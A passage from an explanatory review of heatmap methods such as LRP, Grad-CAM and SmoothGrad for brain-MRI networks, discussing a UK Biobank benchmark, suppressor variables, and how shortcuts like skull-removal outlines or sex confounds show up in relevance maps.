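Comparing relevance with these drops tests faithfulness, while overlap with the mask measures only localization. Oliveira and colleagues' example maps usually miss some of the lesions. The network may have ignored those lesions, since one round lesion is enough to give the answer, or it may have used them and the methods failed to show it. Restoring the lesions one at a time, and then in pairs in case the network can use either one, would help to distinguish these explanations.

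## The UK Biobank benchmark and the dispute over relevance propagation

Planting a lesion gives a heatmap test a known answer, but it also changes the scans. Siegel and colleagues, who found the contradictory ventricle maps in multiple sclerosis, left the scans unaltered and instead had networks predict targets that depend on a known part of the brain. They trained the networks on about 45,000 UK Biobank scans and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted that part. In their August 2025 preprint, SmoothGrad did well, while Grad-CAM and the usual forms of LRP did badly. Grad-CAM and LRP are so common in brain research that the result casts doubt on many published maps. It is less clear whether LRP itself is at fault or only a few popular settings.

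### Targets with a known location

UK Biobank supplies measurements computed from each scan, such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the thickness of one fold of the cortex. Because a network could predict hippocampal volume from the ventricles instead, Siegel and colleagues corrected each measurement to remove such substitutes:

1. Start with 99 measurements for a target deep in the brain, or 444 for a target in the cortex. Drop every measurement of the target region itself, on both sides of the brain.
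2. Compute the *principal components* of the rest. These are weighted sums of the measurements, ordered so that the first captures as much of the variation between people as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
3. Predict the raw measurement r from the first K components by linear regression, and keep only the residual c:

$$c=r-\Big(b_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k\,\text{PC}_k\Big)$$

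If a person's left hippocampus measures 3.9 cm³ and the regression predicts 3.6 cm³ from the rest of the brain, the network has to predict the 0.3 cm³ difference.

The researchers chose K by eye from maps of the correlation between c and each voxel, picking the value that best concentrated the correlation in the target region. Deep targets needed 15 to 75 components, and cortical ones 100 to 425.

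As a control, the researchers set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the blanked scans. If the rest of the brain contained a good substitute for that region, the new networks could learn to use it.

| Corrected target | R², whole scan | R², region blanked | Correlated voxels inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
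| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

The last column shows what share of the voxels whose brightness correlates significantly with the target lies inside the region's mask. Before the correction, this share was between 6% and 42%.

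For nine of the ten targets, the control is good evidence that no other region can substitute for the target. The brain stem is the exception, because networks that never had access to it kept 40% of the original R².

The size of the blanked area is uncertain because the methods section gives the mask a 20 mm margin around the target region, while the appendix gives 2 mm. For a spherical structure with a radius of 8 mm, the blanked volume would be 92 cm³ with the larger margin and 4 cm³ with the smaller one. With the larger margin, the control shows only that the signal is somewhere in an area containing several other structures. The control networks also had 18 layers, compared with 50 in the benchmark networks, so they may have missed a substitute that a larger network could find.

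The correction also doesn't remove the right hippocampus as a substitute for the left. Its first step drops the measurements of both hippocampi, so whatever the two have in common stays in the target. The near-zero R² rules out this substitute only if the researchers blanked just the left hippocampus, and their description doesn't make clear whether they did. This matters because the stray relevance in the LRP maps often appeared on both sides of the brain.

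### From artificial diseases to brain age

The corrected measurements were the first of four stages. In the second, Siegel and colleagues defined two "artificial diseases", each based on a pair of these measurements. Patients with the first disease had a large gyrus rectus (above the 60th percentile) and a small caudate (at or below the 40th). Patients with the second had a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. For each disease, the researchers excluded people between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measurement, which left a group in which about a quarter were patients.

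The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. Calling everybody healthy would be right for about 75%, so the improvement is modest, but it shows that the networks used both regions. A person with a small hippocampus has only about a 50% chance of also having a thick postcentral gyrus, so a network that used the hippocampus alone could do no better than calling everybody healthy.

In the third stage, the networks predicted the volume of real lesions, the white matter hyperintensities near the ventricles. Segmentation software supplied a lesion mask for each person. The R² was 0.93, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.88 as the highest R² for any target. This target had no correction or blanking control. Lesions and ventricles both tend to grow with age, so the networks could again use the ventricles as a substitute for the lesions. A network also has to locate the ventricles to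 determine which lesions are near them, so some relevance at the edges of the ventricles may be correct even though it falls outside the lesion masks.

In the last stage, Siegel and colleagues trained three networks with different random starts to estimate brain age, using 27,513 healthy people, and computed heatmaps for another 1,172. For each person they ranked 101 regions by relevance and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. Chance would give about three. This tests plausibility and is lenient on some errors, because the list includes the brain stem and several ventricles, and a method that highlighted those structures in every scan would score points for them.

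### How the methods scored

Before scoring each brain heatmap, the researchers took absolute values, smoothed the map over about 4 mm, and removed everything below the 99th percentile. If that percentile covers the whole volume of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, the remaining 1% is about 72 cm³. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of relevance inside the mask, is therefore calculated from only the brightest part of each map.

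Two further scores, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, covered eight of the ten corrected targets, leaving out the brain stem and the ventricle. The true-positive rate is the share of cases in which the target was among the three regions with the most relevance. The false-positive rate is the share of cases in which relevance more than 2 cm from the target exceeded the 99th percentile of relevance within 2 cm of it.

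With 20 noisy copies per scan, SmoothGrad had a true-positive rate of at least 0.99 and a high RMA for all eight targets. Input × Gradient also performed strongly, and the paper counts DeepLift among the reliable alternatives. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to these two because it needs no reference image. They object that Input × Gradient implicitly compares the scan with zero, which they equate with the absence of brain tissue. But their preprocessing subtracts 232.55 from every voxel and divides by 414.41. Zero therefore represents an original brightness of 232.55, while the empty background becomes −0.56. This makes the implicit reference a uniformly grey block, which is arbitrary in a different way.

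Grad-CAM, computed at the last convolutional layer, ranked the caudate among the top three regions in 84% of cases and the pallidum in 71%. The rate was 6% for the hippocampus and zero for the putamen and the short insular gyrus. Using a finer grid from an earlier group of layers raised the rate for the hippocampus to 65% but lowered it for the caudate to 8% and for the orbital gyrus from 68% to 4%. Siegel and colleagues conclude that coarse resolution isn't the cause of the failures. They suspect that late layers suit objects built from simpler parts, whereas a lesion may be just a patch of unusually bright voxels.

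LRP had the opposite problem, because its maps showed strong relevance far from the target. The benchmark included four composites, all with the epsilon rule on the last layer. They used either z-plus or alpha-beta on the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule on the first. Lower rates are better:

| False-positive rate | Z-plus | Z-plus, flat first layer | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Alpha 2, beta 1, flat first layer | SmoothGrad |
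|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Putamen | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Caudate | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
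| Mean | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A second architecture, DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern. SmoothGrad's advantage over LRP and Grad-CAM in RMA was also highly significant (p < 0.00001), but that test reflects variation between people. It doesn't show how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the networks, and the paper reports results from several random starts only for brain age.

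### Whether relevance outside the region is an error

Siegel and colleagues argue that relevance outside the target region must be a mistake by the heatmap method, because a network can't predict the target once that region is gone. Their own supplement weakens this argument. The corrected target is the raw measurement minus an estimate based on other regions, so a network needs information from those regions to predict it well. Although the correction removes substitutes for the target region, it therefore introduces suppressor variables.

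The earlier head-size example shows how far this can distort the scores. Let x₁ = s + d now be the target region, s the corrected target and x₂ = d a voxel elsewhere. The exact map for the score x₁ − x₂ was (3, −2), so its RMA is

$$\frac{|3|}{|3|+|-2|}=\frac{3}{5}$$

The benchmark would therefore count 40% of a perfectly accurate map as error. The control wouldn't reveal the problem either. With x₁ blanked, a new network can use only head size, which is unrelated to s, so its R² is 0. In this example the z-plus rule would score highest, with an RMA of 1, because it drops the negative contribution and gives all the relevance to x₁.

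Researchers could usefully run the control in reverse, blanking everything except the target region and retraining the network. In the example, R² would fall from 1 to 0.5, showing that the network needs x₂. If a network trained on only the caudate still reached an R² close to 0.88, suppressors elsewhere could not matter much for that target.

Siegel and colleagues concede that relevance outside the mask could reflect suppressors. They answer that suppressors are "a rather technical insight of model behavior", and that biomedical heatmaps should prioritize regions directly related to the target. This is a reasonable standard for a map meant to describe biology. But under this standard, a low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful to the network, and they go too far in calling the relevance outside the mask "verifiably spurious".

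Suppressors could account for some of LRP's relevance at the ventricles and the brain stem, since both structures are easy to detect and carry information about head size and shrinkage, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. If the score depended strongly on the edge of a ventricle, changing the voxels there should change the score, and SmoothGrad should show it. But for the caudate and the hippocampus, SmoothGrad's false-positive rate was 0.00, compared with 0.59 and 0.72 for z-plus. A gradient can miss a dependence where the score has levelled off, but that would have to happen for target after target. Input × Gradient, which divides up the score as LRP does, also did well. The gyrus rectus is further evidence against suppressors as the main explanation. Its correction removed 425 components, more than any other, so its network had the most context to reconstruct, yet LRP had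 its lowest false-positive rates there. This comparison is rough because the number of components doesn't show how much variation they removed.

LRP's two worst results, for the thickness of the short insular and postcentral gyri, have a different partial explanation. Only 52% and 60% of the voxels correlated with these targets were inside the mask, so the regions outside it were not entirely unrelated to the targets. However, even very weak correlations become significant with the 5,000 scans used to calculate them. The results for the caudate and pallidum are stronger evidence against LRP because at least 99% of their correlated voxels were inside the mask.

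Suppressors do not explain Grad-CAM's failures well. They can add relevance outside the putamen, but the networks could not predict the putamen target without the putamen, so a correct map has to include it. Suppressors could account for a true-positive rate of zero only if at least three other regions ranked above the putamen in practically every scan.

The LRP results may also explain the contradictory maps in multiple sclerosis. If LRP tends to put relevance on the edges of the ventricles whatever the network uses, patients with enlarged ventricles will get more relevance there than controls. The group difference in the LRP maps would then reflect anatomy rather than how the network predicted age. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

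### The reversal on photographs

Siegel and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between photographs and brain scans. Developers chose LRP's composite rules largely because the resulting maps outlined objects clearly, but a caudate nucleus in a brain scan has much softer edges than a dog in a photograph. To test this explanation, they applied the same methods to a 2D ResNet-50 and 7,769 outlined objects from ImageNet. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM achieving high RMA and SmoothGrad doing comparatively badly.

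The reversal fits the hypothesis, but the brain and photograph tests differed in more than their images. Most of the brain networks predict a number (regression), while the photograph network predicts a class (classification). The researchers scored absolute relevance on brains and only positive relevance on photographs, with a cut-off at the 99th percentile for brains and the 95th for photographs. They also had no blanking control for the photographs, so the network may have used the background, in which case a faithful map would score lower for showing it. The difference between regression and classification is probably not the whole explanation, because the artificial-disease tasks were also classification and the paper reports failures across its stages.

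A high score on ImageNet may also be weak evidence about the network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps follow what a network has learned or whatever stands out in the picture. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cat pictures from 4,800 dog pictures. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third, it was absent from training. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the animal.

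The heatmaps barely reflected this. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much relevance fell on the watermark's location, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The five methods, which included two LRP rules and Integrated Gradients, produced maps that resembled the output of an edge filter.

A method that highlights whatever stands out would do well on ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually prominent, and badly on a caudate nucleus next to a dark ventricle. This would explain the reversal, with two reservations. First, the watermark did affect networks that had never been trained with it. Their area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had the watermark, so a faithful map should give it some relevance. Second, Integrated Gradients and the epsilon rule are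 closely related to Input × Gradient, which did well on brain scans, so prominent edges can't be the whole problem. The two studies also aren't independent, because Stefan Haufe co-wrote both.

### The case for and against the standard rules

The best defence of LRP is that Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, performed strongly in the benchmark. Siegel and colleagues therefore blame the composites rather than the LRP framework, and recommend treating LRP with its standard settings as provisional until there are rules developed for brain MRI.

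They also tested only a narrow set of rules, which didn't include the gamma rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods after tuning each one's settings. Its best LRP composite for localization, which used the gamma rule in the middle layers, scored 0.71, compared with 0.55 for tuned SmoothGrad. It also did better when pixels were removed in order of relevance (4.53 against 5.17; lower is better). Well-chosen LRP rules can therefore beat SmoothGrad in at least one setting, but this doesn't show that they would on the UK Biobank targets.

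There are good replies to this defence. The four composites are close to what people use, and Böhle and colleagues made most of their Alzheimer's maps with z-plus. A clumsy implementation is also an unlikely explanation, because the software, Zennit, comes from researchers close to the original LRP group, and the acknowledgments thank Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's inventors, for discussions about the implementation. If LRP-0 turns out to be the best rule for brain scans, Input × Gradient can replace LRP.

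Two of LRP's developers, Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, have also worked on brain age. They co-wrote *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022), which combined LRP with groups of networks trained on data from 2,637 people. The paper predates the benchmark, so it doesn't answer the criticism.

As of October 2026, the benchmark seems not to have been published in a journal or independently replicated. The preprint has placeholders where the links to its code and data should be, which makes replication harder. Its analysis of LRP settings is in a separate manuscript that doesn't appear to be public yet. A follow-up project, the University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, runs from 2026 to 2028 and is meant to produce validated benchmarks and open tools. It won't be an independent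 check, because it is based at an institute where three of the preprint's authors work.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) used UK Biobank and ADNI scans to evaluate seven scores for heatmaps. Only one score, the stability of the maps across networks with different random starts, consistently agreed with clinical evidence, including radiologists' judgments. This result doesn't confirm the benchmark's ranking of methods, and the study measures success by plausibility rather than faithfulness.

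### Separating the possible causes

Siegel and colleagues propose three reasons why the composites fail on brain scans:

- **Edges.** Z-plus and alpha-beta may pull relevance towards sharp boundaries between fluid and tissue.
- **Negative contributions.** These rules discard or down-weight features that lower the output. That may help to find an object in a photograph, but it can mislead when the output is a number.
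- **Extreme intensities.** Voxels with unusually high or low standardized values may magnify the relevance that reaches them.

The explanation based on negative contributions fits the results best. Z-plus can highlight a voxel whose contributions cancel, as with x₃ in the earlier score x₁ + x₃ − x₃. A brain-imaging network could contain filters that respond to the edge of a ventricle but whose outputs cancel in a later layer. LRP-0 would subtract their contributions and show nothing at the edge, while z-plus would highlight it. This would explain why Input × Gradient does well on the same networks.

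Extreme intensities are less convincing as the main cause. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by its voxel's value, so extreme values should harm it too. Fluid also can't have extreme values on this scale, because brightness can't fall below zero and, with the scaling constants given above, even the darkest possible voxel has a standardized value of only −0.56.

Still, the values in the first layer seem to matter. Switching that layer to the flat rule, which ignores them, lowered the false-positive rate in all 16 comparisons in the table. The mean fell by about a quarter for z-plus and a third for alpha-beta. Some of the improvement may come from blurring, because the flat rule also spreads relevance evenly under each filter. Alpha-beta includes negative contributions, but its mean rate was 0.54, only slightly lower than the 0.56 for z-plus. Negative contributions could still be the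 cause, because alpha-beta fixes the totals of the positive and negative parts, so they can't cancel as they do in LRP-0.

An *ablation*, which changes one component at a time, could separate the three causes. It should start with LRP-0 in the same software and with the same merging of normalization layers as the composites, because Siegel and colleagues computed Input × Gradient with a different package. After that, it needs three comparisons:

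| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raise γ in the middle layers from 0 (LRP-0) towards very large values (z-plus) | Negative contributions | Stray relevance grows with γ |
| Add a constant to all voxels and adjust the first layer so that every score stays the same | Extreme intensities | Stray relevance follows the voxels that now have the largest values |
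| Train new networks on scans in which fluid is as bright as the tissue around it | Edges | Stray relevance at the ventricles disappears under z-plus |

The first comparison alone can't distinguish negative contributions from edges, since the same rules would be responsible either way. The third helps to separate them. Edges are the likely cause if the stray relevance disappears along with the bright-dark boundary, while lost cancellation is more likely if it moves to other structures that don't affect the score. The new networks must also predict the corrected targets about as well as the old ones, or the comparison won't separate a change in the heatmaps from a change in what the networks use.

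Scrambling the last few layers of each network would also be a useful test. If the relevance at the ventricles came from suppressors, it should change along with the predictions. If it stayed the same, it would probably come from the early filters and the propagation rule. The comparison with brighter fluid requires training new networks, but the other tests need only extra backward passes through existing ones.

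## Reading a heatmap as evidence about disease

Even a faithful heatmap describes only one network, trained on one collection of scans. To draw conclusions about the disease, researchers who study brain scans usually rely on anatomical agreement. If the map highlights regions that the disease is known to damage, they conclude that both the network and the map are sound. But several other things can produce the same match.

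### What else can produce a match

The edges of the ventricles stand out in every T1-weighted scan, and they are in nearly the same place once software has aligned the scans to a template. Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles, so a method that favours sharp boundaries will highlight an affected region whatever the network has learned. It may also highlight the hippocampus, which borders one branch of the ventricles, especially if the researchers smooth the map.

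The list of acceptable regions is also long, so only a quite unusual map would miss all of them. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier work on Alzheimer's-related changes in the hippocampus, amygdala, parahippocampal gyrus and entorhinal cortex, and in frontal and parietal areas.

Researchers may also choose a method or its settings because the maps look right. In the Alzheimer's study, the correlation between hippocampal volume and LRP relevance weakened from −0.56 at β = 0 to −0.36 at β = 1, and Böhle and colleagues took this as support for a low β. That choice is reasonable if the aim is a map that follows shrinkage, but the map's agreement with shrinkage is then no longer independent evidence that the map is right. Choosing by agreement may even favour the wrong method, since the less faithful maps in the functional MRI comparison agreed better with known brain activity.

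How much a match should count depends on how often it would occur if the network had not learned the disease. Suppose that networks that have learned the disease give a matching map nine times out of ten, and networks that have learned something else do so six times out of ten. Someone who started with even odds should then be 60% confident, after seeing a match, that the network has learned the disease. If the second figure were one in ten, the same match would justify 90% confidence. Estimating the second figure requires control maps made from networks or images that have nothing to do with the disease.

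### Relevance and the size of the hippocampus

Böhle and colleagues compared their LRP result with Guided Backpropagation, for which the correlation with hippocampal volume was 0.10 and not significant. This shows that the two methods differ, but both sets of maps came from the same trained network, so the comparison doesn't show that the LRP result depends on what the network learned.

Healthy people whom the network mistook for patients had an average map with less relevance than that of real patients, but in similar areas. A doctor looking at one of these maps could therefore find colour in the expected places even though the diagnosis was wrong.

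A larger study found a much stronger correlation. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, trained networks on scans of 663 ADNI participants who were healthy, had Alzheimer's dementia, or had mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline that can precede dementia. They tested the networks on 1,655 people from three other samples and computed LRP maps with the z-plus rule on the convolutional layers. In the German sample, total relevance in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.87 with hippocampal volume.

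Hippocampal relevance would correlate with hippocampal volume even if the hippocampus received the same share of the total relevance in everybody. People with a small hippocampus tend to get a higher disease score, and LRP divides that score among the voxels, so they have more relevance in total. Dyrba and colleagues checked for this effect by correlating hippocampal volume with whole-brain relevance, which gave −0.62, compared with −0.87 for hippocampal relevance. The two correlations could have been equally strong, so the gap between them is better evidence than the −0.87 alone. It suggests that the hippocampus gets a larger share when it is smaller.

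A strong correlation is also weak evidence of how much the network relied on the hippocampus. If relevance were always exactly 0.001 times the missing volume, its correlation with hippocampal volume would be −1, but the hippocampus might still account for almost none of the score. In this study, relevance and volume also came from the same data. The network's input was a map of grey matter, adjusted for age, sex, head size and the scanner's field strength. Dyrba and colleagues calculated hippocampal volume from the same kind of map, with the same adjustment, and used one mask for both volume and relevance.

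They also trained ten networks on different parts of the data. The median correlation was −0.84, but the range was −0.88 to −0.44, so a paper based only on the weakest network would have reported much weaker agreement.

A more direct test supports the maps. Dyrba and colleagues took one healthy person's scan and halved the grey-matter values inside a cube 30 mm wide to imitate shrinkage. They moved the cube across the brain and recorded how the disease score changed. The score responded to the same regions the heatmaps highlighted. The test covered only one person, and the cube was much larger than a hippocampus, but the test measures what the network responds to without relying on LRP.

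Hippocampal volume alone separated dementia patients from healthy people about as well as the networks did. Its area under the ROC curve in the three test samples was 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, compared with 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95 for the networks. The networks may well have learned something close to hippocampal volume. If so, the maps confirm a marker that doctors already use, and they give little reason to trust the same method when it highlights something new.

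### Maps from networks that never learned about dementia

The best controls come from a dementia project that trained networks on 854 patients and 854 healthy people, matched for sex, age and scan site. The researchers averaged the LRP maps of 697 correctly classified patients and compared the result with a meta-analysis of 124 articles, which shows where earlier studies had found structural differences in dementia. They then repeated the comparison with maps from three controls: a network trained to tell men from women, a network with random weights, and the dementia network given a scrambled image.

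The real maps had a correlation of 0.64 with the meta-analysis, while the three controls reached 0.41, 0.40 and 0.12. A correlation of 0.4 could easily be mistaken for agreement with the literature, but two of the controls reached it without explaining a dementia prediction for a real scan. Because the real maps did clearly better than the controls, this result supports them more strongly than a correlation without controls could.

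The project also ran a deletion test, replacing the most relevant parts of each scan with cubes of random noise, which the networks had already encountered in training. The mean drop in the dementia score was 0.231 for the real maps and at most 0.009 for the controls.

Two details limit what this result shows about biology. Before comparing the maps with the meta-analysis, the researchers set all relevance outside the brain to zero to remove edge effects. This also removed any sign that a network relied on the empty space next to the brain's outline. The second detail is that the hippocampus was not among the most relevant regions, which were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. The researchers suggest that the network detects shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, so the relevance appears beside the structure. This is plausible, but it makes the hippocampus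 a weaker test of the map.

### Ageing and the relevance of the whole map

Brain-age maps have a similar problem with the baseline. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, compared LRP maps with measured features of the ageing brain in more than 1,850 people from Leipzig, aged 18 to 82. For T1-weighted scans, they used ten networks whose combined predictions were wrong by 4.3 years on average. They summed the relevance in each brain region and correlated it with measurements of that region:

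| Measurement | Regions with a significant correlation in the expected direction | Mean correlation | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the cortex | 42 of 68 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Grey matter volume of the cortex | 44 of 68 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Volume of deep structures, brain stem and cerebellum | 19 | −0.28 | −0.52 |
| Volume of ventricles and other fluid spaces | 5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Most of these correlations could arise even if the maps contained no regional information. The networks started from the average age of the sample, so the relevance in a map adds up to roughly the difference between the predicted age and that average. The total is positive for most old people and negative for most young ones. If a method gave every region the same fixed share of the total in every person, relevance in each region would rise with predicted age. Because the cortex thins with age, relevance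 would also correlate with thickness.

Hofmann and colleagues report correlations without adjusting for age or predicted age. Comparing people of the same predicted age would show whether a thin region receives extra relevance. Ventricle size adds a further problem, because larger ventricles contain more voxels over which to sum relevance.

The study has a stronger test for *perivascular spaces*, the small fluid-filled gaps around blood vessels that become more numerous with age. Hofmann and colleagues compared the relevance inside these spaces with the average for the same person's brain, so differences in predicted age between people could not produce a match. They found no difference on T1-weighted scans, even after widening the masks to include the edges of the spaces. On FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that darkens fluid, relevance in the spaces was higher than the brain's average but not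 higher than the average of the brain's positive relevance values.

Perivascular spaces failed this stricter comparison, which white matter hyperintensities had passed in the group's 2022 work. A test that one feature passes and another fails is more informative than a correlation found in most of the brain. The networks may not have used perivascular spaces, or hyperintensities, which often occur in the same people, may have already provided the information.

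Hofmann and colleagues point out that even untrained networks can respond to strong contrasts, and they used group statistics to average out such noise. Averaging works for errors that differ from person to person, but the edge of a ventricle is in nearly the same place in everyone, so relevance that collects there for the wrong reason will remain after averaging.

### Summaries by region

All these comparisons reduce millions of voxels to a few dozen regions, and the way of doing so can decide which region comes first. Here is an invented map:

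| Region | Voxels | Share of total relevance | Share per 1,000 voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 500,000 | 40% | 0.08% |
| Hippocampus | 4,000 | 8% | 2% |
| A small nucleus | 200 | 1% | 5% |

The cortex has five times as much total relevance as the hippocampus, but the hippocampus has 25 times as much relevance per voxel. Total relevance measures how much of the score the method assigned to the whole region, while relevance per voxel measures how concentrated that relevance is.

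The ranking of regions also depends on the atlas. If an atlas divides the same cortex into 68 equal areas with equal relevance, each area gets about 0.6% of the total. The hippocampus then ranks first by total relevance as well, although no voxel's relevance has changed.

Relevance per voxel has its own weakness. In the last row, the small nucleus scores highest with only 1% of the relevance, which a few stray voxels or a one-millimetre alignment error next to a bright ventricle edge could produce. Shrinkage can also raise this measure without any change in relevance. If a hippocampus shrinks from 4,000 to 3,000 voxels and keeps its 8%, its relevance per voxel rises by a third. This matters for maps in each person's own anatomy, where region size differs between patients and controls.

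A paper should therefore report both measures for its heatmaps and for control maps, along with the size of each region. If the hippocampus also ranks first for a network trained to recognize sex, its rank is weak evidence about Alzheimer's.

### The skull and the outline of the brain

The more serious risk for a biological claim is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't part of the disease. A faithful map may show where a shortcut is, but the location alone is often not enough to distinguish it from disease.

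When Tinauer and colleagues removed the skull from the Graz scans, the highest relevance was at the surface of the brain instead of in the scalp and skull. This has at least three possible explanations. The cortex may be thinner in patients, the whole brain may have shrunk, or the software that removes the skull may cut the brain's outline differently in patients. The first two are effects of the disease and the third is a shortcut, but all three would highlight much the same voxels.

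A simple comparison was more informative than the heatmaps about what the networks used. Tinauer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to the volumes of the whole brain, grey matter and ventricles. Its balanced accuracy was 82.0%, about the same as that of the best ordinary network (82.1%). This supports their view that the networks mainly responded to overall size and shrinkage. The software that measured the volumes didn't use the networks' brain masks, so a cutting artefact is less likely to explain the regression's accuracy.

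In their later study, which used 990 matched ADNI scans, they argue more strongly that removing the skull creates a shortcut. One table in the preprint is harder to reconcile with this, because accuracy was almost the same for ordinary scans with the skull (72.3%) and without it (72.9%). For two of the three black-and-white versions, accuracy was between 52% and 58%, much lower than the figures that support the claim about brain shape. Networks may still use an artificial outline when they have one, but these results don't suggest that they need it.

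*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* interprets the effect of skull removal differently. Removing the skull raised its accuracy on MRI from 78.2% to 82.0%, and it concludes that the skull adds noise. But accuracy would also rise if the network used the outline created by skull removal as a shortcut. To distinguish between these explanations, a study could run the same people's scans through two skull-removal programs and train a separate network on each program's masks, which show only the brain's outline. If one program's masks predict the diagnosis much better than the other's, the extra information comes from the program, because the brains are the same.

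Another response is to discourage the network from using anything outside the brain. Tinauer and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards relevance inside a brain mask. Balanced accuracy rose to between 81% and 86%, depending on how they aligned the scans, and the maps highlighted deep tissue next to the ventricles. These maps look more convincing, but relevance inside the brain is no longer evidence of what the network uses, because training rewarded it and the researchers kept only networks with at least 90% of their relevance there. The added term might also have changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. Researchers could test this by blanking the skull in test scans and checking whether the scores change.

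Heatmaps are easier to justify as a way to find problems than as evidence about disease. *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery* reports that some maps highlighted the skull or even areas outside the head, and suggests using the maps for debugging. The paper used Guided Grad-CAM, which did badly in the randomization tests, so its maps could raise false alarms. These would only lead to extra checks, though, while a false biological finding may mislead other researchers for years.

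### Locating a shortcut that nobody can see

A radiologist can easily notice when a heatmap highlights the skull, but networks can also recognize a person's sex from a brain scan, using features that clinicians generally can't identify. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in the training data are men, a network may use those features to diagnose the disease, and a radiologist couldn't tell this from the heatmap.

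Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the maps of three networks:

- the *test network*, which predicts the disease and may use the shortcut
- a *reference network*, which predicts the disease but learned from data in which sex and diagnosis are roughly unrelated
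- an *attribute network*, which predicts sex

For every test scan, OSCAR averages the heatmap within each brain region and ranks the regions. The median rank over all scans gives one list of regions per network. If the test network uses features of sex, its list should resemble that of the attribute network. But all three lists may be similar simply because the brains are, so OSCAR measures the resemblance that remains after accounting for the reference network. This is a partial correlation. With T for the test network, A for the attribute network and B for the reference network, it can be written as

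$$r_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the test list has a correlation of 0.6 with the reference list, and the attribute list has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference list. If the test and attribute lists correlate at 0.3, their partial correlation controlling for the reference list is 0, because the reference network accounts for all of the resemblance. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

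For the 3D test, Achara and colleagues built a strong shortcut into ADNI data by choosing mostly healthy women and men with Alzheimer's:

| Training scans (people) | Healthy women | Healthy men | Women with Alzheimer's | Men with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | 859 (174) | 21 (4) | 8 (2) | 459 (140) |
| Reference network | 433 (86) | 449 (88) | 182 (57) | 225 (72) |

They computed Grad-CAM maps for 502 other people and divided the brain into 95 regions. The region rankings from the test and attribute networks were very similar, with a partial correlation of 0.89 after controlling for the reference network.

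As an important control, Achara and colleagues took sets of face photographs and chest X-rays and gradually added people who broke the link between sex and label. The networks became more accurate for the group on which they had been least accurate, and the partial correlation fell to about zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. So OSCAR responds to how much a network relies on the shortcut, at least in those 2D tests.

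It also does not measure whether the network contains information about sex. A simple classifier could read a person's sex from the internal values of the most biased ADNI network with an area under the curve of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the reference network. Both networks contained the information, though it was much less useful to the reference network.

The location is less certain than the correlation of 0.89 suggests. If the 3D network reduces the grid 32-fold along each axis, as a standard ResNet-50 does, each Grad-CAM cell in these scans is 32 voxels wide. At one millimetre per voxel, a whole brain has the volume of about 43 cells, fewer than the 95 regions, so neighbouring regions get much of their relevance from the same cells. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

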